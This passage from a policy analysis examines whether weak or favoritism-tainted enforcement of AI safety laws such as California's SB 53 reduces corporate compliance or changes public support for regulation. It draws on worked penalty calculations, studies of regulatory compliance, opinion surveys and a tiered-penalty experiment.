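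Suppose a large developer's safety framework requires two more weeks of testing before a release, and each day of delay costs the company $2 million in profit. If it releases the model early, it has a 20 percent chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. A small developer in the same position loses $10,000 a day. SB 53 does not allow California to fine small developers, so the second column is based on a hypothetical law that does. All the figures except the maximum fine are invented.

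| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a two-week delay | $28 million | $140,000 |
| Expected fine (20% of $1 million) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Reputational loss needed to make compliance worthwhile | More than $139 million | None |

The fine alone would persuade the small developer to wait but not the large one. Even if punishment were certain, the $1 million fine would only equal what half a day's delay would cost the large developer. A regulator could therefore treat both companies identically and still see less compliance from the large one, which outsiders might mistake for favoritism.

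The calculation also changes if the small developer has only $500,000 in the bank. It cannot pay more than it has, so its expected loss is $100,000, and it does better by releasing early.

One early release could involve several violations. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) lists breaking the company's own framework, failing to publish a required document and making a false statement as separate grounds for a penalty. But even ten maximum fines would raise the large developer's expected penalty to only $2 million.

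Some lawyers expect the fine to be more effective. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage companies to comply. That may be right for SB 53's cheaper duties. If an incident report costs $20,000 in staff time, a 20 percent chance of a $1 million fine is ample reason to file it. The fine could therefore be enough to make a company file reports but too small to make it accept the delay.

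SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have changed the result more. It capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, a 20 percent chance of the maximum fine would mean an expected fine of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones. A first offender would then need to fear a reputational loss of only $40 million to be deterred. In Europe, where the maximum is 3 percent of turnover, the same chance of the top fine would cost a company with a turnover of €20 billion an expected €120 million, far more than the delay would.

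### Less obedience without any sense of unfairness

Weak enforcement can reduce compliance even if nobody feels unfairly treated. In the example, the small developer waits only if the chance of a fine is above 14 percent. Suppose budget cuts force the regulator to dismiss half its investigators, and the chance of a fine falls from 20 to 10 percent. The developer now releases early, even if its founder admires the regulator and knows it treats every company alike.

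If the founder reads that OpenAI paid no penalty after the Midas Project accused it of omitting its risk tiers, he might conclude that the regulator protects large companies, or that it rarely punishes anyone. Either belief could lead him to cut his own testing short, and he may not know which one influenced him. A survey showing that founders became less careful after such news would fit both explanations.

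The explanations differ more clearly if the founder is sure that the regulator spares only large companies. His own risk of a penalty is then unchanged, so he would keep testing if he weighed only penalties and profit. Favoritism can still change such a founder's behavior if he competes directly with the favored company. When that company releases early, each day of delay may lose him more customers, which raises his cost of complying.

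### How companies respond to penalties

Considerable evidence suggests that inspections and penalties affect what companies do. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, cite research finding that US Coast Guard inspections and monitoring reduced spills, and that the frequency of inspections mattered more than the severity of penalties. They also cite a review that found environmental enforcement deters both the companies it targets and others. However, an earlier study by Simpson and two colleagues found little evidence that enforcement of the US Clean Water Act stopped companies from offending again.

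Simpson and colleagues also asked business managers whether they would take part in hypothetical environmental violations. The managers were most discouraged by credible legal penalties and by the prospect that people who mattered to them in the company would find out. The second deterrent could be useful in AI companies, where colleagues often see more than regulators do.

This evidence does not prove that companies weigh penalties against profits. Thornton and colleagues tested the steps in that reasoning separately, asking whether companies hear about penalties, whether the news makes them think punishment is more likely, and whether that belief makes them act. They chose eight serious cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in the second half of 2000. In one, a Kentucky chemical plant paid an $850,000 penalty after an acid leak forced 1,000 residents to leave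 their homes. They then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 businesses in the same industries and areas. About 70 percent of the sites had fewer than 100 employees.

Only 42 percent recognized the case from their own industry, but 89 percent remembered at least one fine against another company. Sixty-three percent said hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led their company to act. Most often the company reviewed its environmental program, though 32 percent of respondents reported new equipment.

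People who knew of more penalties did not generally think violators were more likely to get caught, and those who saw detection and fines as more likely were no more likely to have acted. When the researchers described the case from their industry and asked them to guess the fine, 68 percent of those who answered guessed about a tenth of the actual amount.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that news of a penalty mainly reminds well-meaning companies to check that their equipment and routines still work. It also reassures them that companies that cheat don't benefit from it. In AI, a fine against one developer might prompt another to check its safety framework and find that nobody had updated it since the last release.

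The study has several weaknesses as a test of deterrence. The companies described their own behavior and may have exaggerated their diligence, although the researchers point out that most claimed only to have reviewed their programs. The survey also compared the risk people perceived when surveyed with actions their companies had ever taken. If fear of punishment led a company to replace its equipment in 1995 but had since faded, its answers would wrongly suggest that fear had played no part. The researchers also asked about the risks facing a hypothetical violator, because they could hardly ask companies how likely they were to commit the same offense.

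### What small and large companies fear

The same researchers also held longer interviews at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in Washington State and Ohio. In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) report that small companies worried much more about legal penalties than large ones did. Of the electroplaters, which had a median of 32 employees, 90 percent thought the threat of fines and prison strongly motivated their industry, and 60 percent believed a company had to comply or close.

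Yet the electroplaters rarely weighed the odds of being caught. They assumed that inspectors would eventually catch any serious violation and that the penalty could ruin them. Gunningham and colleagues call this "implicit general deterrence". After years of inspections and penalties, companies had come to treat compliance as unavoidable, whether or not they heard about any particular case. This supports the view that penalties matter, but not the idea that managers calculate whether a violation would be profitable.

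Most of the large chemical companies said fines had little effect on them. In the formula, *R* mattered far more to them than *F*, because they feared bad publicity. Angry neighbors could block a plant's expansion, and customers could switch to other suppliers.

Several managers also believed that regulators favored companies larger or smaller than their own. A manager at one of the larger electroplaters said small companies were "under the radar", while a manager at a small one thought regulators would never bother the aircraft industry. Another manager complained that his company had paid $10,000 for testing new equipment late, while a company that had dumped its waste paid only $1,000.

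These managers nevertheless said they complied, so a belief in favoritism does not necessarily lead to violations, at least when a company expects inspectors to catch them. The evidence is limited because the managers were describing their own behavior and many of the companies the researchers approached did not take part. Some managers also said they would be less willing to comply if others were getting away with violations. One thought that without enforcement, he would look at what other companies were doing before writing a check for $80,000 or $90,000. His answer combines two reasons that researchers struggle to separate: a lower risk of punishment and a dislike of paying when others don't.

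### Studies that measured fairness as well

Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, tested both explanations on Australian nursing homes. Government inspectors rated each home on 31 standards in areas such as health care, privacy and safety, and usually returned 18 to 20 months later. The researchers asked the homes' directors how fair the process was and compared their answers with the change in the inspectors' ratings, so they did not have to rely on the directors' own claims about compliance.

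Makkai and Braithwaite found that only one element of procedural justice was linked to improvement. They call it control, meaning that directors felt they could put their case to the inspectors and influence the result. Consistency and impartiality, the two elements that favoritism violates, had no significant link with compliance.

Deterrence did not predict improvement either. The researchers measured it by multiplying the director's estimates of the chance of detection, the chance of punishment and the severity of the punishment for each of five sanctions, from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's license, and adding up the results. Homes did improve more when their inspectors reported often giving credit for good work.

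The result for impartiality is weak evidence about favoritism, because 84 percent of directors agreed that inspectors had shown no bias against them. The question also mentioned personal characteristics such as race, sex and age, not a home's size or connections. The result for consistency is more informative, since only about half the directors thought inspection teams were consistent. The finding about control is weaker because the directors answered after the second inspection, when a good rating may have made them feel that the inspectors had listened.

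Fairness had much more to do with whether directors liked the inspection program. Their overall judgment of its fairness correlated with their satisfaction at 0.54, while their homes' ratings were barely related to satisfaction. A director could resent the inspectors and still comply. If AI companies behave similarly, a regulator that enforces rules unfairly might lose their political support long before it loses their compliance.

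Earnhart, Harrington and Glicksman (2021) surveyed chemical plants that discharged wastewater under the Clean Water Act about how fairly environmental regulators treated them, and compared the answers with the plants' discharge records. Plants that perceived more fairness complied better only under limited enforcement conditions, and in most cases they complied worse. Perceived fairness made federal inspections more effective but state inspections less effective.

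One possible explanation is that some managers call a regulator fair when they mean it is lenient. The plants also discharged on average only about a quarter of what their permits allowed, so many of those that complied "worse" were probably still well within the law. Only 267 of the 1,003 plants that received the survey completed it, and the analysis covered only major plants. Earnhart and colleagues also concede that their check on whether compliance influenced perceptions of fairness, rather than the reverse, may have been weak. Still, the study does not support a simple rule that fairer enforcement produces more compliance.

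In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) asked American environmental professionals to imagine themselves in a manager's position and estimate the chance that they would act as the manager did. In three scenarios, the manager broke the law by ignoring a regulator's order, mislabeling hazardous waste or releasing toxins into a waterway. In two others, the manager did more than the law required by cutting pollution well below the limit or improving security around toxic chemicals.

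Beliefs about fairness and legitimacy mattered in only two scenarios. People who thought they should obey the law even when they disagreed with it were less willing to ignore the order, and people who thought regulators should let individuals defend themselves were more willing to improve security. Rorie and colleagues suggest that these two scenarios differ from the rest because they involve direct dealings with officials. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and a few links could have appeared by chance among so many beliefs and scenarios.

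Legal penalties also had little effect. Their perceived severity reduced willingness to release toxins but not to commit the other two violations, and their perceived likelihood had no significant effect on any of the three. This conflicts with the earlier survey by Simpson and colleagues, although several of the same researchers worked on both. A supervisor's instruction had a more consistent effect, making people more willing to do most of the things described, legal or illegal.

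The study is also a weak test of favoritism because it measured how much people valued fair treatment, not whether any regulator had treated them or their competitors fairly. Only about 12 percent of those contacted logged in to the survey, and people may not do in a real job what they say they would do in an imaginary one.

| Study | Penalties | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Thornton and colleagues | News of penalties prompted action, but not through greater perceived risk | Not tested directly |
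| Gunningham and colleagues | Important to small companies, much less to large ones | Managers complained of unequal treatment but said they complied |
| Makkai and Braithwaite | Expected penalty did not predict improvement | Only having a say predicted improvement |
| Earnhart and colleagues | Effect depended on the type of enforcement and on perceived fairness | Usually linked to worse compliance |
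| Rorie and colleagues | Severity mattered for one violation of three | Mattered in two scenarios of five |

These studies count against the strict version of the view, in which managers compare the expected penalty with the cost of complying. They also do not support the claim that favoritism weakens compliance, because neither consistency nor impartiality reliably predicted it. They best fit the looser idea that companies comply when they expect serious trouble from regulators or the public.

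### Which findings apply to AI developers

Large AI developers probably weigh penalties against profit more carefully than electroplaters do. There are only a few of them, so news of a penalty against one would reach the others within hours, and each can pay lawyers to estimate its own risk. Thornton and colleagues' finding that most businesses had missed an important case in their industry is therefore unlikely to apply to them. AI developers also lack the habit of compliance that yearly inspections gave electroplaters.

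The findings about large chemical companies apply better to AI developers, which also have valuable reputations. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists the loss of public goodwill, alongside the fine, as a risk of breaking SB 53. For the large developer in the example, the prospect of that loss would have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

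It is uncertain whether concern for reputation would restrain AI developers. A chemical company's neighbors can smell a leak, but few people who use a chatbot know whether its developer published a risk tier. A bank that builds its customer service on the model might care more, as large chemical companies did when they audited their suppliers. Reputation is therefore likely to protect the public better against a dramatic failure, such as the attack on Hugging Face, than against a missing section in a safety report.

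Large developers also deal with officials directly, for example when they answer the AI Office's requests for information. If Rorie and colleagues are right about direct contact, fairness could matter to the employees who write those answers. Smaller developers may rarely or never hear from a regulator. This is a problem for the view that favoritism makes firms less likely to obey, because that view seemed most plausible for smaller frontier developers in California.

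The nursing home study suggests that giving companies a say may improve compliance. But if OpenAI did omit the risk tiers it had promised to assign, it failed to comply even with a rule it wrote itself.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The most useful evidence would come from events that change a company's own risk of punishment without changing how fair the regulator seems, or the reverse. The table gives predictions for a small developer that does not compete with the large one, under a law that lets the regulator fine both. "Duty" refers to Tyler's argument that people feel less obliged to obey an authority they consider unfair.

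| What the regulator does | If only deterrence matters | If only duty matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts inspections equally for everyone | Less compliance | No change |
| Excuses the large developer and inspects the small one as before | No change | Less compliance |
| Excuses the large developer and inspects the small one twice as often | More compliance | Less compliance |

The third case would be the most revealing because the predictions for it are opposite. Researchers could look for it in Europe, where small providers face fines too. They would need to ask companies before and after the event how likely they thought a fine was, for themselves and for a much larger company.

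An experiment could test this view without waiting for a real case of favoritism. Researchers could ask compliance staff from AI companies how many days of safety testing they would recommend before a release. All of them would read that a company like theirs had a 20 percent chance of a fine for testing too little. Half would also read that a much larger company had the same chance, and the other half that it had none. If the second group recommended fewer days, deterrence could not explain the difference, provided the larger company was not a competitor. The researchers could then measure how much the risk itself matters by lowering the chance to 5 percent for both companies.

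There are too few large developers for statistical comparisons, so their internal documents may reveal more. California's lawsuit could make some of OpenAI's documents public. Messages in which managers weighed a fine against a launch date would support the deterrence view. Complaints that a competitor had escaped punishment would suggest that fairness mattered, unless managers wrote them only after deciding to skip a test.

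## The view that favoritism makes people want stricter rules

Voters have no duties under AI safety rules, so favoritism can change only which rules they want. On this view, it makes them want more. A voter who thinks California let OpenAI break the law also thinks OpenAI cheats, and she will expect it to behave even worse if nobody is watching. A regulator that punishes one violation in five is still better than none, so she can despise the attorney general's leniency and still want his office to be able to impose larger fines and hire more investigators.

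### A model of distrust and regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) uses an economic model to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. In the model, people learn from their families to be either "civic" or "uncivic". Each person then finds out how much he would produce as an entrepreneur, with any amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. Civic entrepreneurs harm nobody, but uncivic ones harm everyone else, for example by polluting, and the harm is always greater than what they produce. People who don't start a business do routine work, which produces 0 and is harmless.

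Everyone then votes on whether entrepreneurs need a permit. The officials who issue permits come from the same population, so some are uncivic too. A civic official refuses every applicant because he cannot tell who is harmful. An uncivic official sells permits for a bribe of 0.5. A higher bribe would earn him more per permit, but too few people could afford it. Civic entrepreneurs refuse to pay, so only uncivic entrepreneurs who expect to produce more than 0.5 get permits.

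The table shows average production per person, minus harm, assuming each uncivic entrepreneur causes 1.5 units of harm. The 1.5 is an invented figure, and the table leaves out the model's tiny productivity bonus for civic entrepreneurs.

| Share of people who are civic | No permits needed | Officials issue permits | State bans all private business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0 |
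| 0% | −1.00 | −0.38 | 0 |

If everyone is civic, permits only hinder entrepreneurs. If nobody is, every official takes bribes, but permits still help because the bribe keeps out the less productive half of the entrepreneurs. A complete ban would be even better, so people want more control than they have. With these numbers, society chooses permits whenever fewer than about 63 percent of people are civic.

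The model has two stable outcomes. In one, everyone is civic and people can start businesses without permits. Civic people then earn slightly more than uncivic ones, so parents raise civic children. In the other, nobody is civic, and the state requires permits and regulates heavily and corruptly. Civic people can then neither start a business nor collect bribes, so parents do better to raise uncivic children.

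The bribes resemble favoritism, since the companies with the most to gain buy permission and honest ones stay out. But voters in the model cannot make their officials more honest, so their only remedy is tighter control. Californians, by contrast, can elect a different attorney general if they think the current one favors large companies.

### Distrust and regulation around the world

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries, using the number of legal steps needed to open a business as one measure of regulation. Countries where more people said they "can't be too careful" with others required more steps, and distrust accounted for about a third of the variation. The pattern also held for distrust of companies and of civil servants. It did not hold among poor countries, partly because some formerly communist countries had little regulation and high distrust.

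A country can have many rules that its people dislike, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what individuals wanted. They compared people in the same country, adjusting for age, gender, education and income. On a ten-point scale, people with no confidence in major companies were 0.2 points closer to the view that government should take more responsibility. People with no confidence in civil servants did not differ clearly from others. This fits the model's prediction that distrust of officials does not reduce demand for government, but the effect of distrusting companies was very small. The question was also a loose measure of support for regulation, because it asked whether the government should provide for people or people should provide for themselves.

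A 2006 survey of formerly communist countries gave stronger results. People who distrusted foreign companies were 8 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market economy. Those who distrusted their own government were 3 points more likely to say so, although a planned economy would give that government far more power.

Aghion and colleagues say this evidence is consistent with distrust causing a demand for regulation but does not prove it. Other economists doubt that the relationship is so simple. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to stronger support for government intervention?*, point out that people who distrust strangers tend to distrust both governments and companies. Using answers from at least 100,000 people in 37 countries, they found that the effect of this distrust on support for intervention depended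 on how much confidence people had in government and in companies. Pitlik and Rode (2019), in *Radical Distrust*, found that people who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention. Distrust might therefore lead some people to want strict control and others to want none.

A complaint about favoritism is also narrower than distrust of strangers, because a voter may think most people are honest and still believe that her state protects one company.

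### Making the favored pay

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage make an argument closer to favoritism in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*. They argue that societies tax the rich heavily when people believe "the state has privileged the wealthy", and that the higher taxes compensate everyone else. They collected top tax rates on income and inheritance in 20 countries over two centuries and found that these rose dramatically in the era of the world wars. Governments had conscripted workers to fight but had not conscripted wealth, and the owners of capital had profited from wartime demand. According to Scheve and Stasavage, this argument for compensation persuaded people who would otherwise have wanted everyone to pay the same rate.

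Many other things changed in the same period, so the history alone cannot show what people were thinking. *When do people support taxing the rich?* (Alvarado, Querubin and colleagues) tested the idea in an experiment with nearly 4,000 people in Britain. Some read that the COVID-19 pandemic had affected rich and poor unequally. Others read this and also that the government was responsible, either because of its lockdowns or because it had failed to tax excess profits. A control group read nothing.

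News of the inequality alone did not increase support for taxing the rich, but messages that blamed the government did, whether they blamed it for something it did or something it failed to do. Failing to tax profits is similar to failing to enforce a safety rule, because both leave a company with money that a stricter government would have taken or made it spend.

This experiment appears to come closest to testing the view. No one seems to have published a study in which people learned about an AI company's lobbying or a regulator's leniency and then reported which AI rules they wanted. Taxes also differ from safety rules, because a tax can compensate people for a privilege the government has already granted, while a requirement to test the next model does not make up for an unpunished violation. Scheve and Stasavage say that the most direct remedy is often to remove the privilege. Voters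 who reason this way would respond to favoritism toward OpenAI by demanding equal enforcement of SB 53, and they might see no need for a stricter law.

### When distrust lowers support

Distrust can also make people oppose a policy, especially if they have to pay for it. The political scientist Marc Hetherington argues in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that distrust of government reduces Americans' support for programs that ask them to make sacrifices for others. Unlike recipients, who can see whether a benefit arrives, people who pay for someone else's benefit have to trust the government to spend the money well.

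Research on climate policy has found similar results. *Meta-analyses of fifteen determinants of public opinion about climate change taxes and laws* (Bergquist et al., 2022) found that perceived fairness was among the strongest predictors of support. Most of this evidence is correlational, so some people may call a policy fair because they already like it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat et al., 2025) cites several studies in which people who trusted their government were more willing to support costly environmental taxes and regulations, as well as research in which people who distrusted industry were more supportive of regulating fossil fuels. A person who distrusts both government and industry therefore has reasons both to oppose regulation and to support it.

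AI safety rules require little of most voters. SB 53 makes developers pay for the safety framework and the incident reports, and a customer might notice only a later release or a slightly higher price. By Hetherington's argument, voters therefore have little reason to oppose it. The argument would apply more to a rule that makes everyone prove their identity before using a chatbot, or to a tax that funds an AI regulator. A voter who thinks the regulator works for OpenAI has an obvious reason to oppose paying that tax.

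Wanting stricter rules may also cause distrust. *Externalities and Distrust*, by Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues, presents a theory in which the people most worried about a harm lose trust in the government because they consider its rules too lenient. On this theory, a voter already afraid of AI would conclude that officials are protecting the industry, and a survey would find that distrust and support for strict rules are correlated.

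### Trust and support for AI rules

Bullock and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to study support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems. In the raw correlations, people who trusted the government more were less supportive of slowing AI (−0.28) and of bans (−0.20). But many of them also trusted AI companies, and people who trust the companies see less need for restrictions.

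Among people with similar trust in companies and in AI technology, those who trusted the government more supported restrictions more strongly. The table shows how much support changed with each one-standard-deviation increase in trust.

| | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| More trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |

A voter who believes that regulators favor OpenAI may lose trust in both. Based on these figures, if her trust in each falls by one standard deviation and her trust in AI technology stays the same, her support for slowing AI would rise by 0.04 and her support for bans would fall by 0.09. Both changes are close to zero. This is only a calculation from correlations, but it suggests that perceived favoritism could have a strong effect on trust and almost none on support for either policy.

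The measure of trust in government also included beliefs about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the two government figures fell to 0.09. People may support restrictions mainly because they think the government can enforce them, whether or not they think it is fair.

A larger study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no such relationship. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that AI requires regulation ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, with the United States at 5.4. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies predicted a person's answer. The wording may explain part of the difference from the earlier study, because agreeing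 that AI needs some regulation is easier than supporting a ban.

In a University of Southern California survey, 71 percent of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all, and 78 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate data centers. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin cite these totals as evidence that distrust is a "key predictor" of wanting regulation, but the totals do not show whether the two opinions are related. Even if they were unrelated, about 55 percent of Americans would hold both. To show that distrust predicts support for regulation, the researchers would need to report how many of the people who did trust the companies also wanted more regulation.

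The survey does offer good evidence for the more modest claim that many people who distrust the government still want it to do more, as Aghion and colleagues would expect. Fifty-nine percent of respondents did not trust the national government at all on data centers. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 percent must have distrusted it completely and still said it was doing too little.

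### Support for which rules?

Trust did not predict whether people in the seven countries wanted AI regulation, but it did predict whom they wanted in charge of it. Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from government authorities or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally.

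Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. They preferred government authorities to technology firms by only about 3 points. That preference appeared in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between the two.

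The preference for government was stronger among people who trusted their government and weaker among those who trusted technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are less certain than the main ones. The comparisons suggest that people who distrust either companies or government are less willing to let that party write the rules. Someone who believes the two are working together may not want either to write them, but the experiment offered no third choice, such as an independent auditor.

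Perceived favoritism could therefore raise support for regulation in general while lowering support for every specific version on offer:

| What people are asked to support | Likely effect of perceived favoritism | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules in general | An increase or no change | Blaming the state raised support for taxes in the experiment by Alvarado and colleagues; trust did not predict support for AI regulation in seven countries |
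| Rules written by AI companies | A decrease | People with less trust in technology companies preferred government authority more strongly |
| More power for the existing regulator | A decrease | People with less trust in government had a weaker preference for government authority |
| A law that seems to spare large companies | A decrease | Perceived fairness strongly predicts support for climate policies |

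A German survey also found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people considered the EU's planned rules appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The survey did not ask whether the rules favored anyone, so it cannot show how favoritism would affect people's opinion of them.

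OpenAI's request that California extend SB 53 to models in testing would be a useful case. The extension would make the law stricter, so a voter angry about favoritism should welcome it. But a voter who, like many in the Verasight poll, suspects that AI companies propose rules mainly to help themselves might oppose the change because OpenAI suggested it, or because the company wanted the new duty to cover only some incidents. If legislators then dropped the bill, her distrust would have helped keep the law from being extended.

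An experiment could test this by describing the same extension to all participants and telling half of them that OpenAI had proposed it. Researchers would also need to ask all participants whether they wanted stricter AI rules in general, because otherwise they might mistake suspicion of OpenAI for opposition to regulation.

Even strong support may not lead to a stricter law. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization founded by Alex Bores. The AI industry had opposed his failed campaign for Congress. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but AI ranked last among the 13 issues that voters said they cared about. A legislator who weakens an AI bill after meeting lobbyists may therefore lose very few voters, even if she annoys most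 of them.

### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data center construction in various ways, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The article reports that voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

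Distrust could explain why voters chose restrictions over promises of careful supervision. A town can allow a data center on condition that it limits its water use and pollution, but residents then depend on officials to enforce the limits. Residents who have read about xAI running gas turbines in Memphis without an air permit may doubt that officials will. If the town refuses permission, they don't have to trust an inspector. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a complete ban is likewise better than permits from corrupt officials.

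The votes cannot show that perceived favoritism was the cause, because a ballot does not record a voter's reasons. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). A resident who trusts both Amazon and her mayor could still vote against a data center because she expects her electricity bill to rise. Local measures also probably reached the ballot mostly where people were already fighting over a project, so the results do not represent the whole country.

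The results are even weaker evidence of support for AI safety rules. A data center's neighbors live with its noise and its demand for power, while the benefits of its computing go mostly to people elsewhere. SB 53 deals with rare disasters that could affect anyone, and publishing a safety framework doesn't relieve those local problems. Someone could oppose a data center in her town and have no opinion about OpenAI's testing.

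Comparing data centers with other industrial projects would help to separate distrust of technology companies from ordinary objections. If voters reject warehouses or cement plants with similar traffic and pollution just as often as data centers, distrust adds little to the opposition. If they reject data centers much more often, researchers could test whether the difference is largest among people who think officials give technology companies special treatment.

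## The view that different rules for different firms can be fair

Voters can want stricter AI rules without wanting the same rules for every company. Few people would call it favoritism if a city required sprinklers in a 40-story hotel but not in a garden shed, because a fire in the hotel would endanger far more people. Defenders of tiered AI rules similarly argue that fairness means treating like cases alike, and that a startup selling a homework app is not like a company training one of the world's most capable models.

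In Leventhal's terms, a tiered rule is consistent as long as officials apply the same test to everyone. A revenue threshold applies to OpenAI just as it would to an unknown company with the same sales. Officials show favoritism when they excuse a company that meets the test, and legislators do when they choose the test to suit a particular company.

### Why laws use computing power and revenue

The computing power used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger. Models trained with more computing power are generally more capable, and a more capable model can give more help to someone planning a cyberattack. Developers can also estimate how much they will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. If a law covered only "dangerous" models, companies and regulators would argue over whether each model qualified.

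Revenue measures what a company can afford. Suppose that writing a safety framework, running the tests and filing the reports cost $3 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $600 million would spend 0.5 percent of it on these tasks, while a startup with $6 million would spend half. The startup might have to close, even though the same rule applied to both.

Heavy duties on small companies may also achieve less than legislators expect. *The effect of transparent unequal penalty rates on safety compliance* (Kogler, Olsen and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1997 Australian study in which about 40 percent of 360 small businesses did not fully comply with regulations, most often because they did not know the rules.

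### Objections from small and large firms

Small firms worry that their exemption may not last. A legislature could later lower the threshold, or require every developer to obtain a certificate before releasing a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle.

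A threshold can also discourage growth, depending on its level. If compliance costs $3 million, a company that passes a threshold of $500 million in revenue spends 0.6 percent of its revenue on compliance. If the threshold were $5 million, a company passing it would spend 60 percent, and many founders would try to stay below the threshold.

Large firms can reply that neither number measures danger directly. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model using far less computing power. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale has no revenue, so SB 53 would treat it as small. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, said "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). If he is right, exempting small developers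 leaves everyone exposed to their mistakes.

These objections are good reasons to improve the thresholds, but weaker reasons to give every company the same duties. The European Commission can already designate a model below the computing threshold, which deals with part of the problem. But this power gives officials discretion, and a company whose model they designate may suspect they chose it because of the company's nationality or politics.

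### An experiment with unequal penalties

People who accept tiered rules in principle might still resent them when they have to pay more. Kogler and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with 666 people in Britain, who each played the owner of a toy manufacturer in an online game. In each of 18 rounds, players received an income and decided how much of their required safety costs to pay. These costs were 20 or 40 percent of the income, and the chance of an audit was 10, 15 or 20 percent. The researchers paid a bonus based on one random round, so players could earn real money by underpaying.

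The researchers randomly assigned each player a small business or a big one, which had a higher income. For some players, the penalty was 50 percent of the evaded costs regardless of the size of the business. For others, it was 50 percent for small businesses and 150 percent for big ones. Half the players knew only their own penalty rate, and half also knew the rate for the other size of business. The table shows the average share of the required costs that players paid, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

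| Player's business | Equal penalties | Triple penalty for big businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Small, other rate hidden | 67.4% | 62.2% |
| Big, other rate hidden | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| Small, other rate visible | 69.2% | 68.5% |
| Big, other rate visible | 60.6% | 70.4% |

Big businesses facing the triple penalty complied 11.4 points more than small ones when the other rate was hidden, but only 1.9 points more when it was visible. Kogler and colleagues see this as a sign of "backfiring", in which a higher penalty has less effect once people learn that others face a lower one.

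The figures give that reading little support. Tripling the penalty raised compliance among big businesses by 12.7 points when the other rate was hidden and by 9.8 points when it was visible, so most of the deterrent effect remained. The gap closed mainly because compliance among small businesses rose by 6.3 points, while compliance among big businesses fell by 3.2.

Even the rise among small businesses may be partly due to chance. The two groups of small businesses in the top row of the table were in the same situation. Both faced a 50 percent penalty and knew nothing about anyone else's, so only chance can explain the 5-point difference between them. That difference made the later rise look larger.

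The proper test of backfiring is the three-way interaction, which measures whether showing players the other rate changed the effect of unequal penalties differently for big businesses than for small ones. The estimate was −7.4 points with a standard error of 8.8 (p = 0.40), so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −25 to +10. The researchers' conference abstract, *The effect of transparent unequal penalties on compliance with business safety regulations*, describes the interaction as non-significant but still concludes that the results support backfiring. The experiment neither showed that visibility made a difference nor ruled one out, and a larger study might find one.

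Players' opinions do not suggest backfiring either. Among players who could see both rates, those who considered the penalties fair complied slightly more. But players who saw a triple penalty for big businesses did not rate the system significantly less fair than players who saw equal penalties. This is modestly encouraging for tiered rules, although the players were individuals competing for an average bonus of £2.68 and had no shareholders to answer to.

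The results also count against the view that only penalties and profit matter. Even with the highest penalty and the highest chance of an audit, a player who evaded 100 units of cost could expect to lose only 30 in penalties, or 50 if audits also recovered the unpaid costs. A player interested only in money would normally have paid nothing, but players on average paid about two-thirds of what they owed.

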